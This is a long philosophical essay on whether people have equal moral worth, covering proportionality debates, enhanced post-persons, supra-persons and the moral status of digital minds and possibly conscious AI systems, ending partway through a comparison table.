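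One response is never to create super-beneficiaries. Some philosophers think morality is about making people happy rather than creating more happy people, so nobody has a duty to create super-beneficiaries. Shulman and Bostrom reply that a strict version of this view would also give us no reason to limit climate change for the sake of people who do not exist yet. The view also doesn't help us decide how to treat super-beneficiaries once they exist.

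Shulman and Bostrom recommend a compromise that gives 99.99 per cent of resources to super-beneficiaries and 0.01 per cent to humans. By utilitarian standards, this is about 99.99 per cent as good as giving super-beneficiaries everything. Humans might also find it nearly as good as keeping everything, because digital minds could make the world so rich that even a tiny share would be enormous. The compromise seems a sensible way to avoid conflict and hedge against moral error, which are among the reasons they give. But it does not follow from weighing everyone's interests equally, because super-beneficiaries would also gain more well-being than humans from the last 0.01 per cent.

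### How soon such minds might matter

In *Futures with Digital Minds*, Caviola and Saad (2025) asked experts about digital minds, which they define as computer systems capable of subjective experience. Participants estimated what share of total digital-mind welfare, ten years after the first digital mind, would belong to super-beneficiaries, meaning those with over 1,000 times the welfare capacity of a typical human. The median estimate was 7.5 per cent and the most common answer was 0 per cent, but a minority gave large estimates, which raised the mean to 23.1 per cent.

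Sixty-seven people answered the survey in February and March 2025: 18 researchers on digital minds, 18 experts on AI research and policy, 7 professional forecasters, 20 philosophers, cognitive scientists and other academics, and 4 people who reported no specific expertise. Caviola and Saad warn that they probably recruited too many people who consider digital minds plausible or important. For this question, participants also had to assume that the first digital mind would be a machine-learning system created by 2040. The figures are conditional guesses about a single decade, and a low estimate does not mean that super-beneficiaries are impossible or will never matter.

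Some participants doubted that anyone could build such minds so quickly, or thought companies would have little reason to try. Others expected super-beneficiaries to account for either almost none of total welfare or, because each has so much, nearly all of it. A middling estimate from someone with that view may reflect uncertainty about which outcome will happen more than a belief that the share will be middling.

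A few participants questioned whether it means anything to say that one mind has 1,000 times the welfare capacity of another. Shulman and Bostrom describe a similar difficulty for theories based on preferences. A being's choices show how strong its desires are relative to one another, but multiplying the strength of every desire by 1,000 would not change any choice. Choices alone therefore cannot show that one being wants things more than another. Giving every being's preferences the same total weight would largely prevent any single being from dominating, but a digital thermostat, if it has preferences at all, might then count for as much as a person.

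Singer's principle needs a scale for comparing interests, because nobody can give similar interests the same weight without knowing which interests are similar. Two people who accept the principle could therefore disagree about whether to spare the rat or the child only because they disagree about how much a rat can feel.

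## Whether worth must be proportional to its ground

Kagan expects beings with more of the features that confer moral standing to count for more, and Singer denies that they do. Most theories of equality involve the same disagreement about whether worth must come in degrees if it depends on something that does. People who agree about that may still disagree about how far to trust a firm belief in equality when nobody has found a basis for it.

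### The analogy with a pass mark

Even if worth depends on capacities, it need not be proportional to them. Suppose a driving test is marked out of 100 and the pass mark is 60. A learner who scores 61 and another who scores 95 both pass because of their scores, but the second has not passed to a greater degree than the first.

Some moral facts depend on a ground without rising in proportion to it. A patient can give valid consent to an operation only if she understands roughly what it involves, but if she happens to be a surgeon who understands every detail, her consent is no more valid than anyone else's. Other moral facts are proportional to their grounds, as when someone who borrows twice as much owes twice as much.

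A sceptic will answer that a pass mark serves a purpose. The licensing authority has to decide who may drive, and a driver who scores 61 is safe enough. But an ambulance service hiring one driver would have good reason to prefer the learner who scored 95. Valid consent is meant to let patients control what happens to their bodies, and they do not need a surgeon's knowledge for that. The sceptic wants a comparable reason for worth to stop rising at the minimum. Without one, comparing worth to a pass mark only repeats the claim that worth stops rising there, like the rule in Arneson's example about height.

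Carter and Kagan have each offered such a reason. Carter thinks respect forbids us to grade people, and Kagan thinks nobody could apply moral rules with many levels of status. A reason like this would settle the question in favour of equality only if it could convince someone who did not already believe that people are equals. A sceptic could settle it the other way by finding a feature of worth that makes it more like a debt than like consent.

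### A weaker and a stronger principle

Knapp's *Equality and Proportionality* (2007) discusses a weaker and a stronger form of an "ideal of proportionality". The weaker form rules out treating similar individuals in drastically different ways. The stronger form requires differences in treatment to match the morally relevant differences between individuals as closely as possible.

On the invented scale used earlier, a sharp jump in status at 30 violates both forms. A gradual rise that levels off at 30 violates only the stronger form, which rules out giving the same status to humans who score 40 and 90.

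The variations objection therefore needs the stronger form, which is harder to defend. Knapp suggests that arbitrary moral lines trouble people because such lines usually violate the ideal of proportionality. A line between beings owed almost no respect and beings owed none would also be arbitrary, but it would do little harm. If Knapp is right, the common dislike of arbitrary lines supports only the weaker form.

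A sceptic about equal worth could appeal to how we compare animals. Many people think that a dog matters more than a mouse, and a chimpanzee more than a dog, because of differences in their minds. If status rises in this way from the mouse to the least capable person, it would be odd for it to stop rising there. This is a good argument against anyone who ranks animals by their minds, but it has no force against Singer, who does not rank them.

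### From supervenience to grounding

In a 2024 critique in the Journal of Ethics & Social Philosophy, Kirby argues that the debate should not depend on any particular idea of equality, such as equal worth, equal respect or equal rights. He asks only whether all or nearly all humans are equal in some "basic moral property". People must acquire this property in the normal course of life, for example through birth or growing up, and must not be able to lose it easily or transfer it to someone else. It must also matter so much that we rarely, if ever, have good reason to act against it.

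This makes equality easier to establish, since a single property would be enough. But people equal in one basic moral property might be unequal in another, as Husi's condition about other qualities implies, and simply calling them equals would then be misleading.

Kirby next argues that capacities ground worth, and that supervenience does not capture this relation. Supervenience only rules out a difference in worth between people with exactly the same capacities. It is consistent even with a strange theory on which people have less worth the better they reason.

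If worth is also grounded in the capacity to reason, then a woman has worth because she can reason. Kirby notes that her capacity only partly explains her worth, and that the rest of the explanation is a general moral principle, such as that anything able to reason has worth. The dispute about proportionality concerns this principle, which might be that everything able to reason has the same worth, or that a being has as much worth as it has reason. Her capacity would help to explain her worth in either case, so we cannot choose between the two principles just by studying the capacity more closely.

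### The burden of proof

Arneson thinks there is a "pressure of reason" towards the principle that worth rises with the ability to reason. As Kirby explains it, if one property that comes in degrees grounds another, we should presume, other things being equal, that more of the first brings proportionally more of the second. A good enough reason could defeat this presumption, but Kirby thinks believers in equality must supply one. Agenda Bookshop's description of *Do All Persons Have Equal Moral Worth?*, a collection edited by Steinhoff, also places the burden of proof on those who insist that people are equal.

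Others would place the burden of proof on anyone who claims to be superior. Cupit (2000), in *The Basis of Equality*, says that treating people as equals means treating nobody as superior or inferior to anybody else. He considers a negative argument for doing so, that nobody can justify a claim to superiority. But if all such claims fail, this may show only that we do not know who ranks higher, or whether anybody does.

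Which view we should presume may depend on what we are trying to decide. If we only want to know whether people are equal, it is not obvious that we should presume either, because "worth levels off" and "worth keeps rising" are both specific claims about how worth depends on capacity. If we have to decide how to treat people, it also matters which mistake would be worse. Knapp observes that people have often used theories of inequality to support self-serving and deeply harmful policies. That is a good reason to treat people as equals until somebody proves otherwise, but it is not evidence that they are equals.

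### Range properties and bare properties

Believers in equality often try to meet the burden with a property that has no degrees. Kirby argues that they confuse two kinds of property. Being more than ten metres long is a range property, which requires us to draw a line at ten metres, whereas having a length at all is what Kirby calls a "bare property" and requires no line.

Kirby thinks Rawls rests equality directly on a range property and so cannot explain why the range begins where it does. Later writers can better explain this by also using a bare property. On Kirby's reading of Christiano, the starting point is not arbitrary because a new capacity appears there. A being needs a certain level of ordinary reasoning before it can reflect at all on the norms that govern its behaviour and beliefs.

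But the new capacity comes in degrees too, so Kirby concludes that this strategy only moves the problem. Christiano holds that others may not use reflective beings merely as means. Kirby asks why people who reflect on norms much better than others should not have a stronger right against being used this way.

Kirby finds Carter's theory more promising. He takes Carter to argue that agency makes people fit for praise, blame and resentment, and that looking too closely at the capacities behind their choices would explain these attitudes away. Kirby shares the worry that the duty not to look at these capacities might be stronger towards people with more agency. He adds that examining them need not explain agency away. Under the common-law defence of provocation, a court that finds a killer suddenly lost self-control can convict him of manslaughter instead of murder. The court has examined his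 agency and still holds him responsible, though less so.

### Equal potential

Finally, Kirby proposes using the differences between people instead of ignoring them. He imagines a row of boxes ranging from one cubic metre to a hundred. Any box can be empty, half full or full, whatever its size. Kirby calls this "relative potential", and finds the same idea in a 1944 paper by the philosopher Herbert Spiegelberg. According to Spiegelberg, the moral value of an effort depends on how much of their energy and ability people put into it, not on the result.

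Let r be the most good a person is able to do and e the good she actually does. The moral value of her performance is then m = e/r. Suppose the human who scores 40 can do up to 40 units of good and does 30, while the human who scores 90 can do up to 90 and does 45. The second does more good, but the first's performance has more moral value, with an m of 0.75 against 0.5. The value of r rises with capacity, as the sceptic expects. Yet both humans could have achieved any m from 0 to 1, and in this respect they are equals.

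Kirby considers two equally generous and courageous people. One has great abilities and steers a nation through crises. The other has much less ability and lives a good life in a village, where that life matters only to a few people. Kirby tentatively suggests that it is unjust for equally good performances to make such unequal differences to the world, and that we therefore have a reason to equalise people's opportunities to do good.

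This kind of equality may be too easy to achieve. The smallest and largest boxes have the same relative potential, but nobody would pay the same rent for both. Anyone who infers equal worth from equal relative potential would have to show that a person's ability to achieve any value of m is what matters, and not the size of r. It is also doubtful that people have the same relative potential, if Arneson is right that they differ in how well they can try. Kirby presents the proposal as a direction for further work, and grants that it assumes a continuous range of options between a person's worst and best performance and that its moral implications may not be fundamental enough.

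### How much conviction counts

Most people who believe in equality do not depend on Kirby or anyone else to find its basis. They could answer the sceptic as the philosopher G. E. Moore answered people who doubted that the external world exists. Moore was more certain that he had hands than of any premise in their arguments. Similarly, someone might be more certain that people are equals than that worth must rise with its ground.

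Suppose a woman is 95 per cent confident that humans are equal, 80 per cent confident that capacities give them their worth and 99 per cent confident that capacities vary. These three claims and a fourth, that more capacity confers more worth, cannot all be true, so her confidence in the four should not add up to more than 300 per cent. This leaves at most 26 per cent for the fourth. A sceptic who is 90 per cent confident in the fourth claim, and agrees with her about the grounds of worth and the variation in capacities, can be at most 31 per cent confident in equality. Both are consistent, so we need to ask which starting point has better support.

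In his later paper *Basic Equality: Neither Acceptable nor Rejectable*, in the volume edited by Steinhoff, Arneson does not treat the reasons against equality as enough to reject it. McMahan is uneasy in much the same way.

Philosophers' failure to find a basis for equality should also reduce confidence in equality, by an amount that depends on how likely they were to find a basis if there was one. If that chance was 50 per cent, someone who began 95 per cent confident in equality should now be about 90 per cent confident, and someone who began at 60 per cent should fall to about 43 per cent. A strong conviction can therefore survive the failed search if there were already good reasons for it.

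A conviction deserves less weight if people would have held it whether or not it was true. Sagar's history of the belief in equality raises this worry, since the political rivalries after 1945 would have encouraged the belief even if it were false. A recent belief can still be well supported, like the belief that germs cause disease. But some of the best evidence that changed people's minds about equality showed that many supposed differences between races and between the sexes did not exist, or had nothing to do with anyone's worth. This was a good reason to stop ranking people by race or sex, but no similar discovery has shown that mental capacity is irrelevant to worth.

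Arneson also points out that almost everyone affirms human equality, and that people rightly condemn a white supremacist who denies it. When denying a belief brings such strong disapproval, widespread agreement is weaker evidence for it than it would be if people had formed their opinions independently.

The charge that belief in equality is self-serving is less convincing. Professional philosophers would probably do well in a ranking by rational capacity, yet many of them defend equality. The charge applies better to the belief that all humans rank above all animals, which benefits every human who holds it.

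People may also be mistaken about which claim they are sure of. Arneson (2014), in *Basic equality, substantive equality, consequentialism, and priority*, uses this idea against the view that it is valuable in itself for people to be equally well off, suggesting that it gains appeal from similar claims that are correct, including the claim that people have equal basic status. A sceptic could say the same about basic equality. Perhaps people are really certain that nobody may enslave the less intelligent, or that equally bad pains matter equally, and both could be true even if worth varied.

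To find out, we would need cases that only equal worth can explain. Suppose a lifeguard can save only one of two swimmers, who have equally good lives ahead of them but very different abilities. Anyone who is still certain that both have an equally strong claim to be rescued has a conviction about equality itself, not just about cruelty or pain.

People may also believe in equal worth more strongly because they fear the consequences of giving it up. Mcbride (2017) considers the best arguments for equal moral worth "incorrigibly defective", but develops an account of human worth on which political, legal and social equality do not depend on equal moral worth. If that account succeeds, people can examine their belief in equal worth with less fear of losing their equal rights.

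### Experiments on whose life to save

Psychologists have tested whether people treat lives as equal when mental capacities differ. In *Humans first*, Caviola, Schubert and colleagues (2022) asked American adults to imagine two individuals with a fatal disease and only enough medicine for one. Participants answered on a seven-point scale, whose midpoint meant that saving either would be equally right.

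One study compared two humans with different degrees of cognitive impairment. The more capable one had some language and self-awareness and could make basic plans, while the other was not self-aware and could not plan. The researchers told participants that both could suffer equally. A further study used three levels of capacity: an animal's, an ordinary human's and an extraordinary level above both.

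In *Becoming Speciesist*, Caviola, Wilks and colleagues (2025) tested adults and children aged 6 to 10 in the United States and Spain. They told participants a story about a magical snowfall that had made some people very smart and left others unable to speak, solve difficult puzzles or plan for the future. All of them could feel emotions and pain equally. Participants then chose which of two sinking boats to save, or said they could not decide.

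The table shows the results when both individuals were human. The figures for 2025 are approximate because they are inferred from the published averages and standard deviations.

| Participants | Favoured the more capable person | Equal or undecided | Favoured the less capable person |
|---|---|---|---|
| 250 US adults (2022, impaired humans) | 32.4% | 67.2% | 0.4% |
| 253 US adults (2022, three levels of capacity) | 51.4% | 47.4% | 1.2% |
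| 64 US adults (2025) | 55% | 41% | 5% |
| 58 US children (2025) | 40% | 21% | 40% |
| 91 Spanish adults (2025) | 45% | 47% | 8% |
| 94 Spanish children (2025) | 60% | 12% | 29% |

Most adults either favoured the more capable person or had no preference. Most of the American children chose one of the two, but they were evenly divided about which. Their average answer was therefore exactly in the middle, even though most of them did not treat the two people as equals.

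So a large share of adults do not treat lives as equal in this kind of choice, but many of the comparisons were between someone with the capacities of a person and someone who might lack them. A participant could favour the one who can plan and still believe that everyone above a minimum has equal worth. The comparison between ordinary and extraordinary humans avoids this problem, but the 51.4 per cent figure also includes two comparisons involving animal-level capacities.

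A preference for rescuing one person over another may also reflect what each stands to lose. Caviola and colleagues acknowledge that they did not account for differences in lifespan or well-being. If participants assumed that the smarter person had a better life ahead, equal consideration of interests could also lead them to save that person.

Choices between two individuals also do not show how much more one of them counts. The Spanish study came closer to measuring this by asking participants to choose between one really smart person and five less smart people. About 68 per cent of adults chose the five and about 15 per cent chose the one. Most adults therefore seem to give the smart person less than five times the weight of each of the others. This is consistent with equal worth, but also with the ratio of 2.25 from the earlier example of proportional worth.

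The experiments do not suggest that most people rank beings by mental capacity alone. In the 2022 study of impaired humans, 66 per cent favoured a less capable human over a more capable chimpanzee. *Are the folk utilitarian about animals?* (Kahane and Caviola 2022) describes another experiment, in which 918 participants judged whether researchers may kill ten individuals to develop a vaccine that would save a hundred of the same species. Participants objected most strongly to killing humans, followed by pandas, dogs, squirrels, chimpanzees and pigs. The differences among the animals were fairly small, but a ranking by mental capacity would hardly place squirrels above chimpanzees.

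Kahane and Caviola doubt that such findings can settle large questions in ethics. Even if everybody ranked lives by intelligence, it would not follow that intelligent people are worth more. But if an argument relies on a shared conviction that people are equal, experiments can test whether people have that conviction. They can also help show where it comes from. If people believe in human equality partly because they favour their own species, those who consider species morally irrelevant should trust the belief less.

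A better test of basic equality would compare two ordinary adults who differ in how well they reason but have equally long and happy lives ahead of them. It would cover both whom to save and how wrong it is to kill each, since someone might use reasoning ability to break a tie in a rescue and still think the two murders equally wrong.

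## Whether minds that exceed humans would have higher status

Ordinary adults differ in how well they reason, but the gap between humans and chimpanzees is far larger. If there were minds as far above ours as ours are above a chimpanzee's, the belief that all humans are equal would not settle whether those minds had higher status than we do. Much of the discussion of this question comes from the debate on human enhancement, which means using technology such as genetic engineering to increase people's capacities.

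David DeGrazia, who developed the Interests Model, has no idea whether genetic enhancement will ever produce minds that exceed ours. He discusses them because what we say about them affects how we should rank humans and animals now.

### Buchanan's single threshold

Allen Buchanan bases moral status on the ability to give and respond to reasons, which lets beings hold one another accountable. A woman can ask her neighbour why he cut down her tree, and he can justify it or admit that he can't. Buchanan holds that all beings with enough of this ability to be persons have the same moral status, a claim he calls the "moral equality assumption".

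On this view nothing stands above personhood. Buchanan says that somebody who became much better at reasoning would presumably be an enhanced person, not a new kind of being with a higher status. People already differ greatly in such abilities, and we do not conclude that their status differs. Buchanan admits that a higher threshold might be possible even if we cannot imagine one, but he finds the idea unconvincing until someone describes what a being would need to cross it.

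Buchanan also ranks persons above animals, as the Respect Model does. DeGrazia thinks it is hard to do this while denying that anything could rank above persons.

### DeGrazia's society of 2145

DeGrazia imagines the year 2145, when carefully planned genetic changes have produced a separate population of "post-persons". They typically learn ten to twelve languages, and they can easily detect how their biology and upbringing push them towards particular thoughts and actions. They are impartial whenever morality requires it and judge as well under stress as at leisure. Weakness of will is so rare among them that they regard it as a psychological disorder.

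Post-persons do not despise ordinary humans, because they consider such contempt one more group prejudice. But they disagree about what status humans have, and DeGrazia describes four opinions:

- Only post-persons are nearly inviolable. Human interests count as much as theirs, but they may sacrifice a human whenever this does the most good overall. Animals' interests count for somewhat less.
- Only post-persons are nearly inviolable, and humans have the same lower status as other animals.
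- Humans and post-persons have the same full status because they are all persons.
- All sentient beings have the same status.

DeGrazia is unsure who is right, but he thinks post-persons would have about as much reason to rank themselves above humans as humans have to rank themselves above animals. Humans say that they can plan and that animals can barely perceive the future. Post-persons could likewise say that they foresee the future accurately and that humans are poor forecasters and worse decision-makers.

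Buchanan suggested to DeGrazia that accountability makes the difference, since humans and post-persons can both be accountable and dogs cannot. DeGrazia answers that accountability also comes in degrees. A well-trained dog is slightly accountable, because its owner can expect it to come when called and not to bite family friends. Adults can expect a small child not to hit other children. He also holds that a large enough difference in degree amounts to a difference in kind. If dogs have a lower status because they are far less accountable than we are, we should have a lower status than post-persons for the same reason.

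He infers that anyone who ranks persons above animals should accept another level above humans. Humans would still be equal to one another, but not to post-persons. To avoid this result, we would have to stop ranking humans above animals, which he tentatively prefers.

### More admirable without ranking higher

Buchanan replies that DeGrazia's post-persons would be more admirable than us but not have higher status. People already make this distinction when they admire an unusually wise and honest judge but do not think she has a stronger right to life than anyone else.

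He also denies that even the most intelligent dog is accountable for reasons. The dog does seem a weak example. It can learn that biting visitors leads to punishment, but nobody can explain to it why biting is wrong, and it cannot object that a rule is unfair. A four-year-old child is a better example, because the child can partly understand that hitting hurts. This suggests that accountability begins gradually, but not that something equally important begins much higher up the scale.

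Buchanan's best argument is that becoming accountable changes how others may treat a being. They must reason with it instead of manipulating it, may coerce it only under certain conditions, and may hold it responsible for what it does. Buchanan cannot see how any higher degree of accountability could make a comparable difference. This partly explains why status might stop rising above the minimum, which Rawls did not explain.

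A post-person could answer that reliability makes a comparable difference. Beings who never broke a promise might need no courts or police among themselves, but would still need them to deal with us. They might also overrule us for our own good, as adults overrule children without having higher status. But neither difference seems to affect whether they may kill us for their own benefit. Post-persons might therefore have good reason to restrict our freedom even if their status is no higher than ours.

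Buchanan also presents DeGrazia with a dilemma. If any difference in accountability affects status, there are indefinitely many levels of status, and ordinary people are not equal either. If there are only a few levels, DeGrazia has to say where the upper threshold is. Buchanan cannot say exactly where the lower threshold is, which weakens this second demand. But he can say what changes there, and DeGrazia has no similar account of the upper one.

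### What a higher status would add

If persons are already inviolable, it is unclear what further protection a higher status could give. McMahan (2009), in *Cognitive Disability and Cognitive Enhancement*, answers that hardly anyone believes people are literally inviolable. Most of us would accept killing one innocent person if nothing else could stop the murder of a very large number. So inviolability comes in degrees, and some beings could have more of it than we do.

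McMahan supposes, for the sake of argument, that we may kill one innocent person to save about 1,000 others. He imagines "supra-persons", whose mental capacities exceed ours by more than ours exceed those of the highest animals. It might be permissible to kill one human to save only 950 or 900 supra-persons, while killing one supra-person might be justified only if it saved 1,100 or even 2,000 humans. Humans could still be equal to one another, as supra-persons presumably would be.

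These figures do not isolate the effect of status, because McMahan also assumes that supra-persons would live longer than humans and have a greater capacity for well-being. If they lived 10 per cent longer, 909 of their lives would contain as many years as 1,000 human lives. Someone who gave every year of life the same weight could reach similar figures without believing in levels of status. A better test would give supra-persons human lifespans and levels of happiness, and change only how well they think.

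McMahan suspects that Buchanan is right about one thing: simply having more of the capacities we already have would not raise a being's status. But he thinks that enhancement could produce entirely new capacities, much as self-consciousness seems to have emerged from simpler capacities in our animal ancestors. He gives two examples:

- Supra-persons might have libertarian free will, the power to make choices that earlier causes do not determine. Many people believe that this power sets humans apart from animals, but humans may not actually have it.
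- They might directly experience other individuals' mental states while reflecting on them from their own point of view, which could serve morality better than empathy does.

Libertarian free will and the ability to feel other people's pain would not obviously give a being a higher status. If humans turned out to lack libertarian free will, most people would probably conclude that human worth had never depended on it. A being that could feel other people's pain would know better how to treat them, but Buchanan could again say that this made it more admirable without giving it a higher status.

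McMahan concedes that his speculations prove nothing, but he distrusts the view that there is only one important threshold and that it places us at the top and every animal below. This view seems to him "too congenial to be true". That it flatters us is a reason to examine it carefully, though it may still be correct.

### Levels that humans could not describe

Agar, in *Why is it possible to enhance moral status*, agrees that a higher status is possible and tries to explain why nobody can describe it. He first distinguishes a strong threshold, above which no improvement in capacity affects status, from a weak threshold, above which moderate improvements have no effect but larger ones may.

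A language school that sorts students into introductory, intermediate and advanced Spanish uses weak thresholds. Two students in the intermediate class may differ a lot in skill, but one who improves enough will move up. If personhood is a weak threshold, humans can be equal to one another and still rank below post-persons.

To keep humans equal, Agar counts the whole range of existing human ability above the minimum as moderate variation. This works well as long as a wide gap separates humans from post-persons, but gradual enhancement could fill the gap. Suppose the upper threshold is 500 on the invented scale used earlier, and each generation of a family scores 10 per cent more than its parents. Starting from 90, the eighteenth generation of descendants would score just over 500, and their parents about 455. The children would outrank their parents, even though their scores would be proportionally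 much closer than those of the humans who score 40 and 90.

Agar argues that our failure to describe a higher status is not good evidence that there is none, because we cannot properly understand a way of thinking unless we can do it ourselves. Someone who really understands Gödel's incompleteness theorem, a result in mathematical logic, can work through the key steps of the proof. Similarly, if we really understood the reasoning that made a being a post-person, we could do some of it, however badly, and so would be post-persons too.

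This sets a very high standard for understanding. A tone-deaf man can know that musicians recognise melodies, and why they care about them, without being able to recognise any himself. To judge whether a capacity matters to status, we may only need to know what it enables a being to do. McMahan describes the capacities in his two examples in this way.

Agar recommends deferring to sincere beings who reason better than we do, as weaker mathematics students defer to stronger ones who tell them that 0.999 recurring equals 1. He expects such beings to recognise a status above personhood. Practical reasoning, like mathematics, seems to have no upper limit, and the range we know already includes three levels of status: zero for rocks, a higher level for sentient animals and a higher one still for persons. He thinks it would be surprising if the unlimited range above us contained no further levels.

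Three levels are a small sample from which to infer a fourth, and not everyone accepts all three. Singer recognises only a division between things that can feel and things that cannot. Even if there are three, we can explain why each step matters. Once a being can feel, things can go well or badly for it, and once it is accountable, others can reason with it. We would need a reason to expect another change of similar importance before expecting a fourth level. We also cannot be sure what superior minds would tell us, and in DeGrazia's story the post-persons disagree with one another.

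Terrill (2022), in *How I Learned to Stop Worrying and Respect Post-Persons*, argues that anyone who ranks persons above animals out of respect for persons' capacities must give post-persons an even higher status. If full status is the highest possible, post-persons would have it and humans would drop to partial status. But Terrill defines post-persons as having a higher status than humans, so the conclusion follows only if such beings are possible. Buchanan can accept the definition and deny that any being, however intelligent, could meet it.

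### Whether it would be wrong to create them

Agar thinks we should not create post-persons, because their needs would take precedence over ours and nobody has a duty to bring such needs into existence. He assumes that post-persons would treat us only in ways that morality permits, but he worries about how much morality would permit them to do to us.

In the emergencies that McMahan considers, killing someone prevents a terrible harm to many others. Agar adds "supreme opportunities", in which sacrificing someone would bring a great benefit. These arise much more often than emergencies. Most people think researchers may not kill a human in an experiment, even to develop an important treatment, but many accept lethal experiments on monkeys. Post-persons might similarly be permitted to experiment on us. Our bodies might be good models of their diseases, since post-persons would have developed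 from humans.

Whether post-persons would be permitted to sacrifice a human for such benefits depends on why nobody may do so now. Agar considers two explanations. One is that humans are capable of practical reason, which would still be true if post-persons existed. The other is that humans have the highest status of anyone involved, which would no longer be true. He prefers the second because people already use things of lower status to benefit beings of higher status, as when they feed carrots to rabbits or experiment on monkeys to help human patients.

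These examples fit the first explanation just as well, because carrots and monkeys lack the kind of practical reason that makes humans accountable. A better test would be an experiment on monkeys that could benefit only other monkeys. The monkeys would then have the highest status of anyone who stood to gain or lose, so on Agar's preferred explanation the experiment should be as wrong as using humans to benefit humans. Most people who accept animal experiments would probably disagree.

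In Kahane and Caviola's vaccine experiment, participants likewise objected more to killing humans for the sake of other humans than to killing animals for the sake of others of their species. If these judgements are right, humans are protected because of something about themselves, and would not lose that protection just because a superior being appeared.

Agar also doubts that post-persons would make up for the harm. Monkeys have contributed to research on Parkinson's disease, but doctors would not give an expensive new therapy to a monkey before they had treated every human patient. Douglas (2012), in *The Harms of Status Enhancement Could Be Compensated or Outweighed*, replies that this comparison is unfair because humans often mistreat animals, whereas Agar assumes that post-persons never mistreat anyone. A fairer comparison is with animals that humans treat only as morality allows, which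 might be no worse off than if humans did not exist.

Douglas argues that even if post-persons made us worse off, other benefits could outweigh the harm. He imagines a godlike observer who can add persons to a world that contains only animals. The persons would make life worse for the animals, but many of the persons would have rich and fulfilling lives, and it is not clear that the observer ought to leave them out. Post-persons might have even richer lives. And if existing people became post-persons, they would gain extra protection against being sacrificed.

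In other work, Douglas argues that Buchanan's reply to such objections fails, and suggests instead that enhancement might make ordinary humans easier to sacrifice without making the overall distribution of protection worse. Suppose that in a group of ten people, killing any one of them would be justified only if it saved at least 1,000 lives. Five then become post-persons, and the threshold rises to 2,000 for them and falls to 900 for the rest. The average rises to 1,450, but someone who cared most about the least protected would still object, because the lowest threshold has fallen. So the reply depends on how we should compare distributions, and people who agree about moral status may disagree about that.

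Ordinary humans may also have personal reasons to object. Fabiano (2024), in *Persons vs. supra-persons and the undermining of individual interests*, points out that people have reasons to avoid an outcome that would make their own lives worse, whatever the impersonal gains. He also thinks that a person who became a supra-person might have fewer psychological connections with her future self, in which case enhancement might benefit her less than Douglas expects.

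*Could it be permissible to prevent the existence of morally enhanced people?* makes a different objection to an earlier version of Agar's argument. It concludes that we would have a reason to prevent enhanced people from existing only if they would harm us impermissibly, which morally enhanced people are unlikely to do. But permissible harm can also be a reason to avoid a situation. In Agar's example, climate change could leave so little food that some people might starve even if officials rationed it as fairly as possible. Those people could not complain about the rationing, but they could complain about the earlier choices that made it necessary.

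Buchanan is more optimistic. Beings as moral as DeGrazia's post-persons might solve many of our problems and understand our wish to govern ourselves, so giving up the top position could benefit us. Even if it didn't, we might lose only privileges that we did not deserve. A transitional stage, with beings who are more capable than us but not much more moral, could be dangerous. This seems a serious risk, because a technology that improved people's reasoning might not improve their motives.

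### Artificial minds of uncertain status

Enhanced humans would almost certainly be conscious, but we may be unable to tell whether an artificial mind is. Schwitzgebel (2023), in *The Full Rights Dilemma for A.I. Systems of Debatable Personhood*, says that an AI system has "debatable personhood" if it is reasonable to think it might deserve the same moral consideration as a human, but also reasonable to think it might deserve far less. The phrase describes our evidence about the system, so the system's personhood might not be debatable to people who knew more.

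This creates a dilemma if firefighters can save either one human or a computer that runs six such systems. If the systems are persons, choosing the human means letting six persons die to save one, but if they are not, choosing the computer means letting a human die for machines that have nothing comparable to lose.

Schwitzgebel argues that an AI system could in principle be a person. Two beings can differ in moral status only if they differ in some relevant way, and some possible AI systems would not differ from humans in any such way. He denies that an AI system would matter less because it could be copied or because we made it. Its makers would owe it more than they owe a stranger, much as parents have special duties to their children. But he assumes that consciousness is essential, so a system with no conscious experience would be far short of a person, whatever it could do.

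Schwitzgebel says the problem becomes even more perplexing when a possibly conscious system is superhuman. We would need to know whether it is a person and also whether humans are past the final threshold, which evidence of its consciousness would not establish. If we are past it, a conscious system with vastly greater abilities would be our equal, but if there is another threshold above us, the system might be our superior.

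How much this second uncertainty matters depends on how much higher a status could be. Suppose someone thinks there is a 90 per cent chance that a system has no moral status, a 9 per cent chance that it is a human's equal and a 1 per cent chance that it has a higher status. If the higher status is worth twice as much as a human's, the system has an expected weight of 0.11 humans. If it is worth 1,000 times as much, the expected weight is about 10.1, and almost all of it comes from the least likely possibility. A person who weighed lives this way would save the system before ten humans, even though she thought it probably had no moral status. McMahan's figures for supra-persons, which at most double the number of lives needed to justify a killing, would not produce such extreme results.

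### Persons who may feel nothing

In *Artificial Persons*, Howells-Whitaker and Lazar (2026) deny that a person must be conscious. They rely on Rawls's two moral powers, a sense of justice and a conception of the good, and argue that an AI system could have both without being sentient. It would then be a person and have the same moral status as we do.

The argument uses the version of this idea in Rawls's later book *Political Liberalism*, where he looks for a conception of the person that reasonable people can share even if they disagree about the nature of the mind or soul. If sentience were required, a system's political standing would depend on a dispute that neither philosophers nor scientists seem close to settling.

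Howells-Whitaker and Lazar do not think that current systems have the two moral powers, or that future systems will develop them spontaneously. Developers would probably have to build them in. A system would also have to persist, since a person exercises these powers over a whole life. A copy of a language model that runs for a few minutes might be sentient, but it is much less clear that it could be a person. A system would not have to be superintelligent, since general ability broadly comparable to an ordinary human's would be enough.

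They describe four ways to respond to the possibility of artificial persons:

1. Add a requirement of sentience to Rawls's conception, so that these systems do not qualify.
2. Abandon Rawls's conception.
3. Treat artificial persons on exactly the same terms as humans.
4. Accept them as persons, but rethink what persons owe one another when they differ so much.

Howells-Whitaker and Lazar consider all four options defensible but tentatively prefer the last. Artificial persons would differ from humans in what makes them the same individual over time, what they need to continue existing and why they cooperate with others. For example, a woman who is unconscious for a month loses a month of her life, while a computer program that is paused for a month and then restarted might lose very little. The two could have equal status but different rights against interruption.

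This view implies that a system far above human level would have the same status as humans, not a higher one, as long as it had both powers. Arneson's objection to Rawls's threshold applies here too, since a sceptic will ask why a vastly better sense of justice should make no difference.

The disagreement about sentience may matter even more. A superintelligent system might feel nothing but have long-term aims and keep to fair rules. Schwitzgebel would consider it far short of a person, and Singer would say it had no interests. On Howells-Whitaker and Lazar's reading of Rawls, it could be a full and equal member of society. They argue that seeing humans only as subjects of good and bad feelings would be grossly inadequate. This is true, but it does not show that anything can matter to a being without feelings. Their case is stronger as an argument about how a society that disagrees about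 consciousness should assign political standing.

They recommend studying whether AI systems are acquiring the two moral powers, alongside existing research on AI welfare. They also urge governments and AI companies to decide deliberately whether to create artificial persons.

### What each position implies

The table compares what the main positions imply for a conscious, accountable mind far above human level. "Humans" means those humans who are persons.

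| Position | Status of the superior mind | Are humans equal to one another? | Could it be right to sacrifice a human for it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worth rises steadily with capacity | Higher | No | Yes, and more easily than for another human |
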